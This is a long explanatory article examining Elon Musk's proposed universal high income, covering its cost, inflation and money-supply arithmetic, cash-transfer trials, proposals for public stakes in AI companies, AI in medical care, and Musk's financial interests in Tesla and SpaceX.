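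Both sides of the equation equal total spending on new goods and services. Suppose an island has $100, each dollar changes hands five times a year, and the islanders bake 250 loaves a year and nothing else. They spend $500 a year, so a loaf costs $2. If the government prints another $100 and gives it away, the price rises to $4. If the islanders also learn to bake 500 loaves a year, the price stays at $2, and if they can bake 1,000, it falls to $1.

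Musk's claim is therefore correct if output grows faster than the money supply and money keeps changing hands at about the same rate. American prices fell for much of the late 19th century partly because farm and factory output grew faster than the money supply.

Velocity can change, though. Musk cites the pandemic cheques as a model for his own, and in 2020 Americans saved much of that money, so velocity fell. Velocity recovered as they started spending again, and inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. The cheques contributed to that inflation, as did shortages and expensive energy.

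AI had not brought general deflation by late 2026. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 2.1% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The rate was 5.3% in the second quarter, according to an earlier release from the bureau.

Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist who used to advise India's finance ministry, thinks Musk is wrong to assume that jobs and human wants are limited. He argues in Business Today's *Elon Musk's universal high income will bankrupt any nation* (2026) that people already have more than the richest person in 1800 could have imagined, so by Musk's logic the 21st century should have neither jobs nor inflation. This is a good reply to Musk's belief that robots will satisfy every want. But Musk's claim about inflation doesn't depend on that belief, because prices can stay level while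 people want more, as long as spending grows no faster than output.

Sanyal also says that a universal high income (UHI) would bankrupt any government that tried it. For the United States, inflation is a more likely danger than bankruptcy, because the government borrows in dollars and can create them. Greece could go bankrupt, because it can't create euros on its own.

Sridhar Vembu, who founded the Indian software company Zoho, calls Musk's idea "dystopian". He argues in Business Today's *AI impact* (2026) that if machines produce so much, competition will lower prices, and the government only has to enforce its laws against monopolies. Musk expects prices to fall too, so they differ mainly on whether people will need cheques as well. Vembu expects people to keep valuing human farmers, teachers, nurses and priests. People will still need the cheques unless there are enough of those jobs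 for most of them to earn wages.

### The cost of $100,000 for every adult

Musk hasn't said how large a universal high income would be. If each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States received $100,000 a year, the payments would cost about $27 trillion a year. The economy produced roughly $32 trillion in the year to September 2026, so the government would have to collect about 84% of everything Americans produce.

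A quarter of output is a more realistic limit. Federal, state and local governments already collect about that much in tax. Unless the payments replaced existing programmes, total taxes would double to around half of output, a higher share than in Denmark or France. For $27 trillion to be a quarter of output, the economy would have to grow to $108 trillion at today's prices, more than three times its present size.

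If the economy kept growing at the third quarter's annual rate of 4.3%, it would reach $108 trillion in about 29 years, or in 56 years at the second quarter's 2.2%. It would have to grow 13% a year to get there in ten years, by which time Musk expects money to be irrelevant. Moll and Imas think even 10% is very unlikely that soon. A payment of $50,000 is much easier to imagine, because it would require growth of 5.4% a year.

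Falling prices wouldn't make a universal high income easier to provide. If everything cost a tenth as much, a cheque for $10,000 would buy what $100,000 buys now, but people or machines would still have to produce the same houses, meals and medical treatment.

The $27 trillion overstates the burden in one way, because it doesn't subtract the money that comes back in tax. A surgeon who receives $100,000 and pays $100,000 more in tax costs the government nothing. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has studied universal basic income (UBI) for decades, reports that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from more than 9% half a century ago. This must be a net figure, because sending about $16,000 to every adult would cost more than 13% of GDP before any of it came back in tax. Subtracting the tax reduces the cost of a UHI much less, because most American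 adults earn less than $100,000 and couldn't pay back the whole cheque.

Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calls UHI little more than a new name for a generous UBI. He thinks Musk could be right about inflation, but that relying on this every year would be wishful thinking. At some point the government would probably have to tax wealthier people so that they spent less.

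### Creating the money instead of taxing for it

Musk's posts are about the money supply, not taxes, so he may want the government to create the money. By law, the Federal Reserve creates money, not the Treasury, but Congress could change that.

M2, the usual measure of the money supply, covers cash, bank deposits and other savings that people can spend easily. It was $22.4 trillion in December 2025, according to Trading Economics, which uses Federal Reserve figures. One year of payments would add $27 trillion, more than doubling the money supply. If each dollar were spent as often as before and output grew by 4.3%, prices would also more than double. By the end of the year, a $100,000 cheque would buy only what $47,000 buys today. A retired couple's $20,000 in the bank would lose more than half its value, so savers would pay for much of the programme through inflation rather than taxes.

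The same equation gives the amount the government could create without raising prices. If velocity doesn't change, the money supply can grow only as fast as output:

| Growth in output in one year | New money without inflation | Payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | $1.0 trillion | $3,600 |
| 13% | $2.9 trillion | $10,800 |
| 100% | $22.4 trillion | $83,000 |

Even if the economy doubled in a year, new money wouldn't quite cover payments of $100,000 each. The payments could rise as the economy grew, but after ten years of 13% growth they would be only about $37,000. These are high estimates, because they assume that banks stop creating money by making loans, which is the source of most new money today. If people held on to more of their money, velocity would fall and the government could safely create more, but counting on that would be risky after the inflation of 2022.

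Musk's mechanism could pay for a modest basic income if growth became very fast, but a high income would require taxes or some other claim on the income the machines generate. His July remark to The Economist that he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax" was closer to a workable plan than his April post.

### Why land, schools and attention could cost more

P is an average, so it can stay level while some prices rise a lot. Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, objected on X that people receiving Musk's proposed high-income cheques would all compete for "the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle".

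Suppose 300 families want to live near a good school, but only 100 houses are close enough. If every family gets an extra $100,000 a year, there are still only 100 houses. Families bid against each other until 200 give up, and most of the extra money goes to the houses' original owners.

A universal high income could also raise the price of human attention. Someone who already receives $100,000 a year is unlikely to look after a stranger's parents at night for $18 an hour, so families who want a person rather than a robot would have to pay much more.

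Since 2000, the official price of televisions in the United States has fallen by more than 95%, partly because statisticians count a better picture as a price cut, while college tuition and hospital prices have more than doubled. Widerquist writes that middle-class Americans have a few more gadgets than they used to but find it harder to pay for rent, education and medical care.

If this continued, a family could easily end up no better off. Suppose a family spends $50,000 a year on manufactured goods and $50,000 on rent, schooling and personal care. If robots made the goods 80% cheaper and everything else doubled in price, the family's bills would rise from $100,000 to $110,000.

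Robots could build faster transport that puts more homes within reach of the good school, and a land tax could recover some of the money that goes to landowners. But the best school would still have a limited number of places.

### What cash trials can test

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks a UBI could be a practical answer to job losses from AI, because nobody knows how many people will lose work or for how long. Unemployment insurance depends on having worked before, so a graduate who can't find a first job may get nothing. She would tax the companies that benefit from AI, according to *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026). Such a tax would also slow the adoption of AI and give workers more time to find other jobs. But slower adoption would be a drawback for Musk's plan, because it would mean slower growth and less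 output to share.

Marinescu's main worry is political. She fears that the people who get rich from AI will ask, "Well, why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" Even small payments have met resistance. Stockton, California, gave more than 100 low-income residents cash for two years, and cities in 35 states followed. *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Republicans then tried to ban such programmes.

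OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped finance, ran one of the largest American trials. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group.

People who received $1,000 spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, mostly on food, rent and transport, and they gave more to relatives and friends. They felt less stress and had less trouble affording food in the first year, but these benefits then faded. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less and were about two percentage points less likely to be in work, though most people with jobs kept them.

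That is encouraging for a basic income, but it's weak evidence about a high one. A sensible person wouldn't give up a career for an extra $12,000 a year for three years, but many people would if they expected $100,000 a year for life. If they quit before robots could replace them, output would fall just as the government was sending out more money.

The trial also couldn't show how universal payments would affect prices, because a thousand people spread over two states are too few to push up rents in Dallas or Chicago. OpenResearch didn't have to tax anyone to make the payments, so the trial couldn't show the effects of funding them through taxes either.

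Alaska comes closer, because it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In a 2022 paper, Marinescu and Damon Jones compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in the share of people with jobs, though more people worked part-time. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, so the Alaska findings are also evidence about small payments.

### Giving the public a share of AI companies

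In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a public fund similar to Alaska's oil fund, but financed by AI companies. Every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would have to give the fund half of its stock. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values those shares at $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American.

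The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services, according to its summary. Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, so SpaceX would presumably have to split off xAI. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt workers or the public. The president would nominate its members from a list Congress drew up, and the Senate would confirm them.

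It isn't clear where the first $1,000 would come from. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends, and many AI companies don't make a profit. Sanders's answer was "We will see what happens", and he pointed out that the public would lose nothing because it wouldn't have paid for the stock. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

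To pay every adult a high income, such as $100,000 a year, the fund would also need to hold $540 trillion and pay out 5% of it annually. That is 77 times Sanders's estimate of the fund's size.

Altman used to support UBI but now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him. Compute is the processing power that runs AI, so instead of receiving cash, a person might own a share of a data centre's capacity and use or sell it. Altman told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but he couldn't support a 50% stake (Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*).

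Altman has proposed a much smaller stake. OpenAI offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its equity to a public fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In July he suggested that all the leading AI companies give 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At Sanders's valuation and payout, that would pay each American about $100 a year. Sanders also wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no", but a 5% shareholder can't block a company's decisions.

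In October, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund that would give money to nonprofits and directly to some groups of people, and Musk then pledged one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027 (Associated Press' *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026)). 凤凰网's *Anthropic设公共利益基金、马斯克赠SpaceX股票，AI财富分配方案引发关注* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, values Anthropic's gift at $75 billion to $100 billion and Musk's at about $11 billion. Musk called his the first of many such steps. His gift would take about 1% of the SpaceX shares he held in June.

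| Scheme | Who pays | Who decides | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's federal cheques | Taxpayers, or savers through inflation | Congress and the president | Not stated |
| Sanders's fund | Owners of AI companies | A public commission with half the votes | About $1,000 a person each year |
| Altman's 5% stakes | Owners of AI companies | Mostly the companies | About $100 a person each year |
| Musk's share gift | Musk | Musk | About $150 for each child, once |

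A public fund has a clear advantage over cheques of a fixed size, because its payments would grow without a new law each time if AI companies became as valuable as Musk expects. If he is wrong, the government wouldn't have promised money it can't raise. But a fund that owns 5% of the companies would leave most of the gains with private shareholders.

### Whether to stop saving for retirement

On *Moonshots* in January 2026, Musk advised people not to worry about saving for retirement. HousingWire reports that he said such saving would be irrelevant if any of the predictions from that conversation were true, a condition that many headlines left out. *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion* (Terzo, 2026) reports that he renewed the claim on 29 October, calling such saving pointless.

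Financial advisers mostly disagree. An opinion piece for Fox News called it "reckless advice" for ordinary people, who don't have Musk's billions. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) consulted seven financial and technology experts, who told workers to keep planning for retirement. Varghese, in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, argues that cheaper services matter less than changes in a person's pay and biggest bills. Rent, for example, could rise even if AI made nearly everything else cheap.

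The advisers have the better argument, even for someone who thinks Musk is probably right. A 45-year-old who saves $500 a month for 20 years, and earns 5% a year after inflation, will have about $205,000 in today's money. If abundance arrives, she will have given up some holidays and restaurant meals unnecessarily. If it doesn't, and she hasn't saved, she may have to live on Social Security, the US state pension, which Terzo says typically pays $2,095 a month.

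Savings would matter most if AI and robots produce the abundance Musk predicts but the government doesn't pay a universal high income. A worker's wages might then collapse while AI companies became enormously valuable, and shares in a retirement account could be her only claim on what those companies produce. Cash would be a poor way to hold savings if the government created trillions of dollars to pay everyone.

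Someone who expects to be much richer later can reasonably save a little less now, and paying off high-interest debt may be a better use of the money. But giving up saving entirely means trusting Congress to provide a universal high income. Congress hasn't yet agreed on how to pay for Social Security benefits, and the program's retirement fund is on course to run out in the early 2030s. Benefits would then fall by about a fifth unless Congress acts.

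## Whether everyone could have better medical care than Musk

Musk promised everyone in the world better medical care than he gets, which is a clearer standard than he set for any other part of his age of abundance. Superintelligence would, almost by definition, diagnose patients better than any doctor, but somebody or something would still have to treat them.

A case from Nairobi shows how much that can involve. In 2026 Njeri, a clinical officer who sees patients on her own, examined an infant with help from an AI tool that double-checks her work. Through her stethoscope she heard a whoosh, a sign of a heart defect that she thinks she would have missed without the tool. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medication. He may also need surgery, according to Michigan Public (2026).

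The AI contributed knowledge, but the infant also needed skilled hands to examine him and perhaps to operate, supplies such as medicine, and access to a specialist, which somebody had to pay for. Musk's promise requires all of these for everyone.

### Diagnosis and advice

Njeri's tool, AI Consult, is one of the few that researchers have tried on thousands of real patients. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly chose 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to use it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they typed and suggest changes.

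Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and for 2.0% of the others. But the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more. So the AI may have helped a little or not at all.

The AI did improve the diagnoses and treatment plans that the officers wrote down. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of both when the officer had the AI. They also reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts, and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases. The experts thought that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified,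 so many patients probably missed out on good advice that the AI had given.

An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), had a similar result. Across 39,849 visits, it found fewer clinical errors with AI Consult but no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes.

AI can also question patients itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults in Boston chatted by text with AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Doctors who rated the results without knowing their origin thought AMIE's diagnoses were about as good as those of the doctors who saw the patients, but found the human doctors'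 treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

That comparison wasn't entirely even. The human doctors could examine the patients and had AMIE's transcript, although in 16 of 60 survey responses they said they hadn't had a chance to read it. AMIE had only what patients typed. But the study left out emergencies, pregnancy and mental health, and a doctor watched every conversation. These doctors never had to stop one, but one of them had to correct AMIE when it described a patient's past operation as upcoming. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it made anyone healthier.

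Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a test on real emergency-room records, also in Boston, in which an AI model outperformed two experienced physicians. At triage, when staff knew least about the patient, the AI's diagnosis was exact or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the better physician. The AI worked only from text, so it couldn't see, for example, that a patient had turned grey.

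Some of the most impressive results come from tests on simulated, text-only patients. In two papers in *Nature*, AMIE and a German system called MIRA matched doctors in such tests, and in places beat them, at diagnosis and treatment planning, according to The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis*. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that Microsoft's tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, which a general physician would often refer to a specialist.

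People without medical training may get much less out of the same AI. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they liked. The models dated from 2024, and a newer one that asks good questions, as AMIE does, would probably close part of the gap.

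Musk's claim looks likely to come true for medical knowledge, perhaps within a few years. The studies with real patients all used models much weaker than the best of late 2026. Musk can already phone several professors of medicine, but if an AI becomes better than all of them, his money will give him very little advantage in medical advice, because AI can be cheap to run. The one used in Kenya cost only four cents per patient.

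### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

An AI that knows the right treatment still can't prescribe it unless the law allows it to. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so its mistakes are unlikely to do lasting harm. A physician oversees the system in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

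Utah had already allowed another company, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions with AI in a pilot program. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how doctors gradually check less of the AI's work.

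| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Issues new acne prescriptions | Renews prescriptions for long-term conditions |
| Price | From $4.99 a month | $4 per renewal |
| At first | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | A doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug |
| Then | A doctor reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient | Reviewers check about 10% at random |
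| Later | A doctor checks a weekly sample | The same |

Stages like these are good at revealing common mistakes but often miss rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such mistake in the first 500 patients.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months and states that it isn't an endorsement. Nolla must still obey federal law, and the agreement doesn't stop patients from suing over physical harm. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the earlier pilot with Doctronic. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

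Utah chose conditions where a doctor's decision is often routine. If regulators want a year of supervised use for each new type of treatment, which would be reasonable for something like chemotherapy, permission could easily come years after the AI is good enough.

### Surgery and nursing

On *Moonshots* in January 2026, Musk predicted that in about three years Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best humans. By then, he said, there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than human surgeons on Earth.

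The world had about 1.1 million specialist surgeons, according to a 2015 count. Even if Tesla's Fremont line reached its full rate of a million robots a year in late 2027, nearly every Optimus built by January 2029 would have to be a surgeon to match that number. Musk's schedule for fixing the robot's remaining problems would leave only about a year for it to learn surgery and for doctors to test it on patients.

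The best-known evidence that a robot can operate on its own comes from Johns Hopkins University. In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues trained a surgical robot on about 17 hours of video of surgeons at work. One part of the AI watches the operation and gives instructions in ordinary words, such as "move the left arm a little to the right", and another turns them into movements. The robot then operated on eight gallbladders taken from dead pigs. Each time, it completed all 17 steps of finding, clipping and cutting the duct and artery without human help. It was slower than a surgeon and corrected itself about six times per operation.

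This is an advance, because soft tissue moves and no two gallbladders look alike. But dead organs don't bleed or move with a patient's breathing, and the robot did only part of the operation. Eight operations are also too few to show that the robot is safe. A robot that failed 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Human surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, so it would take thousands of operations to show that a robot is as safe.

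An earlier Hopkins robot stitched the intestines of four living pigs in 2022, under supervision. Machines are already routine in some human procedures. In laser eye surgery, a computer steers the beam, and a billionaire gets much the same treatment as a schoolteacher. Surgery will probably continue to change one procedure at a time, more likely with specialised machines than with humanoid robots.

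Robots might make a bigger difference in nursing, because it takes so many hours. Round-the-clock care takes about 8,700 hours a year, which costs about $157,000 at $18 an hour. Musk can afford that, but most people can't. A durable humanoid might cost $1.23 an hour, or under $11,000 a year. But it would have to wash a frail person and lift them out of bed without ever dropping them, and no humanoid on sale in 2026 can do that.

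### Drugs, scanners and organs

AI can help design a drug in days, but testing it in people takes years. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. Better designs should raise that share, but testing whether a drug prevents dementia over five years still takes at least five years. Superintelligence could shorten that wait only if it predicted the results so well that regulators accepted its prediction in place of a trial.

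Robot factories wouldn't necessarily make a new drug cheap either, at least until its patent ran out.

Scanners are closer to the goods that Musk expects robots to make plentiful. In a survey published in 2018, Godwin Ogbole and colleagues counted 84 MRI scanners in West Africa for more than 370 million people. The United States has well over 10,000 for a slightly smaller population. Cheaper manufacturing would help a lot. But each scanner also needs steady electricity, spare parts and someone to repair it, and a robot technician could do only the repairs.

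Organs are the hardest part of medical care to make plentiful. More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, and surgeons performed about 48,000 in 2024. Money already helps some patients get one sooner. Patients can join the waiting lists of several hospitals, but only if they can reach each one within hours, which is much easier with a private jet. Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, lived in California and received his liver in Tennessee in 2009. Since 2024, surgeons have transplanted gene-edited pig kidneys into living people, and one early recipient kept his for nearly nine months. If pig organs last, or if scientists learn to grow human ones, the waiting list could disappear. Until then, better diagnosis might lengthen it by finding more people who need a transplant.

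### Who pays in the United States

The reporter who interrupted Musk to ask about people without jobs was asking about access to medical care. More than 150 million Americans get health insurance through an employer. Someone who loses their job can usually keep this insurance for up to 18 months, but has to pay the whole premium, which averaged about $27,000 for a family in 2025.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created marketplaces where people without insurance from an employer can buy their own, often with a subsidy. Larger subsidies introduced during the pandemic expired at the end of 2025. Enrolment then fell from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). The Trump administration attributes the fall to its efforts against fraud, but many people's premium payments also at least doubled. Some people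 who left found other insurance. In a poll reported in KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?*, 9% of the 2025 enrollees said they had become uninsured, which would be about 2 million people.

Medicaid, the government programme for people with low incomes, is also becoming harder to get. From January 2027, a law passed in 2025 will require many adults to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Some people are exempt, but a bookkeeper who loses her job to AI could lose her employer's insurance and then not qualify for Medicaid because she isn't working. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the changes to Medicaid could leave 10 million more people uninsured over a decade (Fortune, 2026).

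All this adds to an already large number of uninsured people. CDC's *Health Insurance Coverage Early Release of Estimates 2025* estimates that 28.0 million people, or 8.3% of the population, were uninsured in 2025, up from 27.2 million the year before. The Census Bureau's figure, which Stanciuc cites, is 26.7 million. It is lower mainly because it counts only people who were uninsured for the whole year.

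Stanciuc also cites Peterson-KFF Health System Tracker figures showing that the United States spent $14,775 per person on health care in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable rich countries, and that Americans live about 3.7 years less. Some of the gap in life expectancy comes from guns, car crashes and drug overdoses, which better doctors can't prevent. Still, the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, gets unusually poor health results for the money it spends.

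Cheaper labour would help. If half of the $14,775 pays for people's work and machines could do all of that work for free, the bill would fall to about $7,400 per person, roughly what people in comparable countries already pay.

Musk's universal high income, if it existed, could solve the problem the reporter raised. A couple receiving $100,000 each could easily pay a $27,000 premium. A smaller payment might not be enough. At the growth rate of late 2026, the government could create $3,600 per adult without inflation. That wouldn't cover a single person's premium, which averaged more than $9,000 in 2025.

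The government could also pay for the care directly. *Elon Musk Endorsed Socialist Healthcare Before Campaigning Against It* (Perez, 2026) reports that Musk once said the government "should take care of" health care. In September 2026, days before the lunch, his political action committee was running advertisements that attacked Democrats as socialists for supporting government-run care.

### Where doctors are scarce

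For most of the world, the alternative to an AI doctor would be no doctor. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in December 2025 that about 4.6 billion people lack full access to essential health services. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9. Closing that gap would take about 4.5 million more doctors, each needing about six years of training.

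AI could provide much of their knowledge almost at once. If everyone in the region saw a clinical officer four times a year and AI checked every visit for four cents, the checks would cost about $200 million a year. They might pay for themselves, since patients in the AI group of the Kenyan trial each spent 15 cents less on antibiotics.

Better decisions could save many lives. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital, so the quality of their care was a large part of the problem. The trial's benefit was small or absent, but Penda Health, which runs the clinics, already audits its officers' work regularly. A remote clinic with one overworked nurse has more room to improve, so the gains there could be bigger.

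The same trial shows that medical advice often doesn't lead to tests or treatment. Across both groups, officers classed 3,025 people as at risk of diabetes, but only 166 of them had a test. Of the 285 people who learned that they had high blood pressure, 59 started treatment. The trial doesn't show why, but a patient who can't afford a test or a daily pill gains little from a correct diagnosis. Surgery is even harder to get. A commission of *The Lancet*, a medical journal, estimated in 2015 that 5 billion people can't get safe, affordable surgery when they need it.

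### The best care of today and the best care of the future

Musk compared everyone's future care with the care he gets now, which is a much easier standard to meet than the care he will get in the future.

In 1924, Calvin Coolidge Jr., the president's 16-year-old son, got a blister playing tennis at the White House. It became infected, and he died within days, although he had the best doctors in the country. Antibiotics, which became widely available in the 1940s, would very probably have saved him. Today, a family with very little money can get better care for an infected blister than a president could buy then. But a century later, some people still don't get such basic care. Pneumonia, which antibiotics can often cure for about a dollar, kills around 700,000 young children a year.

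Musk's claim could come true in the same way. By the 2040s, an ordinary patient might well get a better diagnosis and better drugs than any billionaire got in 2026. The rich could still be far ahead, because they would get first access to new treatments, scarce organs and human nurses.

For someone who is ill, the more important question is how long everyone else would have to wait. Drugs that kept people with HIV alive arrived in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year, and over the next two years rich countries set up large funds to pay for treatment in poorer ones. More than 30 million people were taking HIV drugs by 2024. But more than 10 million had died of AIDS in the eight years after 1996, most of them in African countries where hardly anyone could get the drugs.

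## What Musk stands to gain, and how his past forecasts have fared

Musk knows more about Tesla's robots and xAI's models than almost any outsider, which is a reason to take his predictions about them seriously. He also stands to gain or lose more money on them than anyone else. Forbes put his fortune at about $890 billion in December 2026, nearly all of it in Tesla and SpaceX, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla, SpaceX call off merger talks after valuation deadlock* (2026).

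### The Tesla pay award

On 6 November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved the largest pay award in corporate history, with about 77% of votes in favour, excluding abstentions. According to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), Musk can earn up to 423.7 million shares, about 12% of the company, in twelve equal parts by September 2035. For each part, Tesla has to meet one more business goal and reach a higher market value, which it must sustain for months. The required values rise from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion.

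At $8.5 trillion, the shares would be worth about $1 trillion. Musk has to pay the grant-day price for them, about $142 billion in total, so his gain would be closer to $880 billion.

Eight of the twelve business goals are yearly profits, measured before interest, tax and some other costs, of $50 billion to $400 billion. The other four are about products. Tesla's results for the third quarter of 2026, which 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, summarises, show how far it had got with most of them:

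| Goal | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| 20 million cars delivered | More than 10 million |
| 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driving software | 1.74 million |
| 1 million driverless taxis in service | A small fleet, which had driven nearly 3.2 million km without a driver |
| 1 million robots delivered | None |

A robot counts as delivered when someone outside Tesla takes control of it, so robots working in Tesla's own factories don't count. But the definition of a robot covers any mobile product that uses AI and isn't a vehicle, so machines much simpler than Optimus might qualify.

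A million robots is a thousandth of the billion that Musk expects by 2036, so he could earn the entire award in a world that was still far from abundance. He couldn't earn it just by talking up the share price, though, because he normally has to meet the business goals as well.

The business goals have two exceptions. From September 2028, Musk can earn shares on market value alone if something outside Tesla's control badly hurts its chances of meeting a goal for robots, driverless taxis or FSD. The agreement lists government restrictions on these products as an example. The business goals also no longer apply if another company takes control of Tesla.

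The last shares would become fully his in September 2035, a few months before the year he expects money to be irrelevant. Wanting them can still be consistent with that forecast, because the shares also carry votes, and votes over Tesla's robots would matter a great deal even if money didn't. Musk can use the votes as soon as he earns each block of shares. He told investors in October 2025 that he wanted enough influence over Tesla's "robot army" that nobody could throw him out after he had built it.

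### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Musk owns about 42% of the company, according to Fortune (2026), but has about 82.4% of the votes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026). The difference comes from his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Only Class B shareholders can remove him, and before the public sale he held 93.6% of those shares, investingLive (2026) reports.

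SpaceX had a market value of about $1.79 trillion in early December, so Musk's stake was worth about $750 billion. A 10% rise in the share price would make him $75 billion richer. He can also earn up to a billion more shares for meeting goals that include a settlement of a million people on Mars (Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026)).

AI is now SpaceX's largest source of revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that AI brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, just over half of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue. A year earlier, AI revenue was $813 million, according to *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (EconoTimes, 2026).

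Much of this money comes from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google rather than from xAI's own models. SpaceX's AI revenue also includes revenue from X, Grok and Cursor, a coding tool it acquired. Anthropic pays $15 billion a year under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. If those payments are spread evenly over the year, they make up about half of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter. Musk therefore profits from the growth of AI even when a competitor makes the better model.

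SpaceX's capital spending on AI was also more than twice its AI revenue in the quarter, at $16.4 billion. To justify that spending, it needs demand to keep growing very fast.

### How the prediction supports the share prices

SpaceX told investors that its products could compete for a market of $28.5 trillion. Morningstar calculates that AI makes up 93% of this, or about $26.5 trillion, which is more than four-fifths of what the US economy produces in a year. AI probably could not earn that much without doing a large part of the world's paid work, which is also the first step in Musk's argument for abundance.

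Musk has forecast that SpaceX will have $1 trillion in revenue by 2030, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. At its third-quarter rate, SpaceX would take in about $58 billion a year, so its revenue would have to roughly double every year to meet the forecast.

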